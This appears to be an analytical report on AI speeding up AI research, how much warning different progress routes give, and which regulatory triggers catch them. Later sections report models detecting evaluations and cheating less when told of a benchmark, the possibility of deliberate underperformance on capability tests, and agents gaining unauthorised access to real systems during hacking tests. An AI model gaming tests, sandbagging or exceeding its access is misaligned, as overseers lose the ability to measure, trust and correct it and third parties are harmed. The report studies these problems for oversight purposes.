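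Scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is much less sure how much AI contributed. Its 80% figure is a guess about the current speed-up, and it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Models still could not make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further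 acceleration over the next year.

All of this concerns well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are starting to reach the maximum scores on the tests. Anthropic also redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, which outsiders would need to estimate *r*.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in September, reports that by mid-August agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a human researcher. Agents' success rates rose on two-to-four-hour tasks and on longer ones. Between March and October, the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but at only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models.

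These figures measure activity more than progress. In September an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with unclear outcomes. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Researchers ran more experiments, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because tasks that AI cannot do will take up more of researchers' time.

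Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this plausibly makes each researcher more than twice as productive, a much weaker claim than an eightfold gain.

### Faster climbing or distant designs

Automated research could help laboratories refine the transformer more quickly or find a very different design. The public record of discoveries gives some idea of which is more likely.

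In August 2026, Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes of slope in that record around January 2026. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes three different patterns:

- **Software flaws:** discovery sped up sharply. The encryption library OpenSSL disclosed 39 security flaws by early August, compared with six in all of 2025.
- **Mathematics:** discovery probably sped up, but progress is hard to measure. The number of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, roughly doubled between January and July, which says little about their value.
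- **Algorithms:** none of seven records showed a clear acceleration. AI had contributed five improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun, but they made up a fairly small share of the total progress.

Cunningham and Rush found the third result puzzling. People may have spent more on using AI to look for security flaws. Laboratories may also keep their best algorithms secret, and Anthropic has deliberately limited how much one of its public models helps with frontier AI development. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the two researchers expect some mistakes remain.

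Later results in theoretical computer science were much more impressive. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that in October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers and compute Fourier transforms (which split a signal into its frequencies) in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. According to the mathematician David Harvey, experts had widely believed that multiplication could not be done faster than this bound. In November, OpenAI proved that about *n*√(log *n*) operations are enough for the Fourier transform in a standard model, and that no method can do better. For a million data points, that is about 4.5 times fewer operations than *n* log *n*, ignoring constant factors.

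AI had already helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Stephen Smale included in his 1998 list of problems for the next century. Such results are good evidence that AI can find ideas far from what experts have been trying, and they are hard to describe as small refinements.

They are weaker evidence about AI design, because a mathematician can check a proof without training a model. Suppose a laboratory sets aside 10²⁶ operations, the computation of one training run, and tests new designs with 10²² operations each, which is enough for 10,000 tests. If its AI researchers propose a million designs, 99% will go untested, and some of those that fail the small tests would have worked at larger scale.

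Small tests are still useful. METR (2026) notes in its study of the NanoGPT contest that the Muon training method was later used in large Chinese models, although training such a small network is very different from training one a thousand times larger. AI could also help researchers develop a theory of which designs will scale well, since mathematics is where AI has improved most visibly. Such a theory would narrow the options, making it much more promising to try designs very different from existing ones.

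There is no public example yet of automated research finding a successor to the transformer. AI seems to be speeding up gradual progress, which may be enough to produce dangerous capability if the current paradigm can reach it.

### Naam's sceptical case

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts that AI helps to improve itself but does not expect a runaway process. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks, and that large gains in activity produce only small gains in progress. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, AI may have to keep improving just to maintain the current pace. The history of the semiconductor industry partly supports this, since the industry needed more and more researchers to keep Moore's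 law going.

The best answer comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), which Naam appears to use for his chart of the loop's strength. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

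They therefore agree with Naam that the loop is not yet strong enough. But on their figures it would need to be about 1.7 times stronger, rather than five to ten times, and they see signs that it has been getting stronger. Over 14 points on the index, about a year of progress, a 9% return would make research 3.3 times as productive, and a 15% return seven times as productive.

Both estimates are rough. Whitfill and Cunningham say the most uncertain step is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. AI might also become very good at AI research without improving as much at other work. The loop could then speed up with little effect on the rest of the economy.

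Naam wrote in September that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. Six weeks later, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. He may still be right, since one doubling is not runaway acceleration. But the doubling is hard to reconcile with the idea that better AI is only keeping the pace steady. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

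When AI does AI research, the resulting feedback loop can be dangerous even if it would fade on its own, because it can greatly speed up progress while laboratories are still adding chips and money.

### Smooth against effort, abrupt on the calendar

In Forethought's fastest example, software quality rises smoothly with total research effort, with no jump when AI systems take over the research. With an *r* of 3, each doubling of quality takes about 26% more research than the last, whether people or AI systems do the work.

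In this example, five doublings take 74 days. At the old rate of one every six months, they would have taken two and a half years, so software would be 2.3 years ahead of its old trend. Even with an *r* of 0.7, it would be about 1.7 years ahead after 300 days.

If a laboratory released nothing during those 74 days, its next model would look like a sudden leap to everyone else. People with inside access may also be slow to recognise the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

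## How much warning each route gives

An early warning threshold is useful only if people still have time to act after a model crosses it. That time depends on how fast AI is improving, how far below the dangerous level the threshold is set, and whether capability jumps in between.

### A simple model

If a capability doubles at a steady rate, then

*warning time = doubling time × number of doublings between the warning level and the dangerous level*

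Suppose people take alarm when AI can do tasks that take an expert 16 hours, and AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. Both thresholds are purely illustrative. Nobody knows which task length marks the start of danger, if any does. Getting from 16 to 167 hours takes log₂(167 ÷ 16), or about 3.4 doublings. METR's older and newer estimates of the doubling time then give these results:

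| Progress | Doublings that give warning | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.4 | 24 months |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 3.4 | 12 months |
| Doubling every 3.5 months, with a jump that removes two doublings | 1.4 | 5 months |

This jump would be tiny by AI Impacts' standards, since two doublings at that pace are only seven months of progress, but it would remove more than half of the warning. Setting the alarm at 4 hours instead of 16 would restore those seven months, but it would then go off so long before the danger that many people might ignore it.

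Measurement errors also affect how much warning there would be. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths were less certain, because skilled people differ in how long they take over the same task. A systematic error as large as those differences would multiply or divide every task length by 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings. At the faster pace, the alarm could therefore go off four months early or late.

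The dangerous level also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) cautions that a model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can't take over all shorter tasks, because some are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. An attacker who can try repeatedly can succeed with much lower reliability. If dangerous projects were as messy as research inside OpenAI, where Naam found task lengths 33 times shorter than benchmarks implied, the dangerous level would be five doublings further away, which would add about 18 months. But METR's tasks already include cybersecurity, so this extra time may not apply to hacking.

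### Steady refinement

When laboratories improve their models steadily, anyone who tests the released models can see the earliest signs of dangerous capability. The models begin to complete parts of a dangerous project, then occasionally all of it. The UK's AI Security Institute may see these signs slightly sooner because, according to a UK government factsheet, it tests leading systems before release as well as after.

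Even if AI improves gradually, it is hard to predict when warning signs will appear. In January 2026, Cotra gave a one-in-five chance that AI would handle tasks longer than about 40 hours by the end of the year. By November, models could handle tasks of roughly that length.

A year is enough time to write new tests, improve security and fix many of the software flaws that a coming model could exploit, but it is probably too short for new legislation. Illinois enacted a law on frontier AI in July 2026, but the independent audits it requires do not start until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. To use a year's warning, governments therefore need to have already passed rules that take effect when the warning comes.

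### Refinement sped up by automated research

The first signs of automated research would appear inside the laboratories, as AI ran more of the experiments and each internal model arrived sooner than expected. If each doubling of AI capability took 20% less time than the one before, a warning that would last a year at a steady pace would last about nine months. If the pace doubled as soon as the warning began, the warning would last six months.

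Outsiders would see little of this, since laboratories can keep the evidence secret, as Anthropic mostly did after METR's assessment. Even insiders may not know what the evidence means. According to METR, much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how laboratories divide their computing power. These figures would help most if companies published them often, since a six-month warning period could begin and end between two annual reports.

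A company also loses part of its warning if it acts only on judgements about finished models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two of Anthropic's documents from November. In a securities filing, the company declared that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. In the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it judged with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true.

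Laboratories can act faster than legislatures if they choose to. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that they could slow AI development by using their chips for something else. In one of its examples, a company cuts the share of its computing power used to improve capabilities from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that places independent evaluators inside the companies and sets speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

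### A new design that starts weak

A new design could improve for years before it sets a record. Suppose the old design has stalled at 16-hour tasks, and a new one can only do 15-minute tasks, but that length doubles every 3.5 months. The new design needs six doublings, or 21 months, to match the old one, and another 12 months to reach the dangerous level. Someone who follows the new design from the start has 33 months of warning, while someone who follows only the best score sees a reassuring lack of progress for 21 months and then has 12 months left.

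Specialists working on the design are the most likely to notice in time, along with large laboratories that compare it with their own designs. With nearly three years, they could study how the design behaves, work out which existing safeguards still apply, and publish what they find.

Experts as a group may not give much warning of a breakthrough. Griffith's report dismissing the jet engine came about a month before Whittle's first engine ran. Alexander Fleming insisted that penicillin suited only surface infections while Howard Florey and Ernst Chain were developing it as an injection. But people remember these cases because the inventions worked. Experts also argue about ideas that never work, and in lithography they confidently expected a successor decades too soon. Expert disagreement and doubt are therefore poor guides to how close a breakthrough is.

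Crude early versions are a better warning sign. Whittle's engine took four years to get from its first run to its first flight, and the first lasers had little practical use. Nuclear weapons had no such crude version, partly because their materials were so scarce that engineers had good reason not to use them on a test device that would be useless as a weapon. Small AI models are cheap to train, so researchers would probably build weak versions of a new design first, as they did with lasers.

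### A new design with computing power waiting for it

A new design gives much less warning if it can immediately use computing power that already exists. Suppose researchers show that a design works in a training run of 10²² operations, and suppose it would become dangerous at 10²⁶. Training runs growing fourfold a year would take more than six and a half years to get from the first size to the second. But the industry has already completed runs of over 10²⁶ operations, so a leading laboratory could train the new design at that scale in a single run lasting a few months.

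Copies of finished software mostly replace slightly worse software, as AI Impacts points out, so running more of them does not cause a jump. But extra computing power in training makes the model itself better, so a design that looked mediocre in small tests could come out of its first large run far ahead of its rivals.

The first sign would be unusually steep improvement from one small test to the next. The laboratory would then move many chips to an unfamiliar project. Its staff would see both signs, but an auditor with access to its computing records might see only the movement of chips. Developers could test the model at intervals during training and stop the run if a dangerous ability appeared. But they would have little time to invent safeguards for a kind of system they had never run at that scale, so the best time for an outside review would be before the large run began.

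If Byrnes is right that a small team could build such a system with modest hardware, nobody would see chips moving at all.

### How smooth progress can still surprise people

**Private models.** Laboratories have stronger models than the ones they release. Suppose the best private model is seven months ahead of the best public one, and task length doubles every 3.5 months. The public is then two doublings behind, and its warning falls from 12 months to five, the same as after the jump in the simple model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a system called only "Model 2" alongside Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its analysis that dangerous abilities might change suddenly with scale.

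**Gaps between tests.** METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation of about a thousand runs, which takes at least one to two weeks because people have to fix faults and check for cheating. METR doesn't test every model, and in May 2026 it had no results for several recent ones, including GPT-5.5. That month it also warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues reported results from much longer tasks in November. At 3.5 months per doubling, the length of tasks that models can complete would have more than tripled between May and November. An alarm set at 30 hours could not have worked reliably during that time.

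Testing sometimes stops. AISI reported in August 2026 that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its hacking tests. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

**Models that notice tests.** AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. METR's notes describe an experiment in which AI agents explored 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart,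 often because the setting looked fake.

Noticing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it cheated 34% of the time. After peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative.
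- cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness shaping Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% or less in earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did.

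Tests can therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is. These experiments also measure models' behavior more than their capabilities. To shorten the warning of a dangerous capability, a model would have to deliberately underperform on a capability test. If it appeared able to complete tasks only half as long as it really could, people would lose one doubling time of warning, or three and a half months.

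### Danger without an alarm

A long warning is of little use if nothing prompts people to act on it. Suppose a regulator steps in only when a new model can handle tasks at least twice as long as the last one could. If laboratories release a model every two months, and task length doubles every 3.5 months, each model can handle tasks about 49% longer than the last one could. The regulator never acts, although after a year AI can handle tasks nearly eleven times as long as at the start.

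*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradual AI progress could do permanent harm. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, companies and states have less reason to care what people want. Each replacement may make sense by itself, and anyone who refuses loses out to competitors. People who have lost their economic power may then find it harder to protect themselves through politics. This could happen without any surprise large, frequent or general enough to violate DeepMind's conditions.

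People who find gradual progress reassuring can answer that it leaves time to learn from smaller failures. For example, after its incident in August, AISI restricted its agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. This took about two months, less than one doubling time even at the faster pace.

Other lessons took longer to learn. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but somebody had accidentally left it connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, from January, until August, and the length of the tasks that models can complete would have doubled twice in those seven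 months.

Learning from failures also requires that somebody can identify and correct them. This works well for a misconfigured test but less well for the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because there may never be a day when something clearly goes wrong.

### What sets off a response

Companies mostly rely on tested capability. They name abilities that they would consider intolerably risky without enough safeguards, then test whether their models have them. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. Evaluators can ask novices to work through a simulated attack with and without the model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

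Laws rely more on computing-power thresholds and incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

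Each kind of trigger works better on some routes than on others:

| Route | Tested capability | Computing power used in training | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady refinement | Works if the tests keep up | Misses gains from better methods | Work if people find small failures quickly |
| Automated research | Works, but leaves less time | Misses gains from better methods | Leave less time to learn |
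| New design that starts weak | Works if somebody tests it | Misses small early versions | Work if early versions are in use |
| New design with computing power ready | May come too late | Catches a large run but not a small one | May begin with a catastrophe |

Capability triggers are the most direct, but they depend on good tests. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected. A company can also set its threshold too high or move it. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By August, Anthropic had changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

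Computing power is easier to define than capability, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to how capable a model is. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the computing threshold in California's SB 53. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold must follow the law's general rules for frontier developers, but it has to publish reports only on new models that are also above it. The brain-like design that Byrnes expects would need about 2×10²² operations. California's threshold is 5,000 times higher than that, and the European one is 500 times higher.

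Limits based on pretraining loss would catch some improvements in method that a compute threshold misses, but Kaplan thinks a complete system would also have to cover what those limits miss, such as gains from reinforcement learning.

Dean and Larsen want companies to record all their computing and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. They estimate that with extra checks, the error could be as low as about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. Such audits could expose a large shift of chips to a new design. But if a laboratory used 10²⁷ operations in a year, that 6% margin would be enough for 3,000 training runs of the size Byrnes describes.

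Incident triggers don't require anyone to predict which ability will be dangerous, but they depend on somebody noticing the incident. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a developer that took seven months to discover one could still report it on time.
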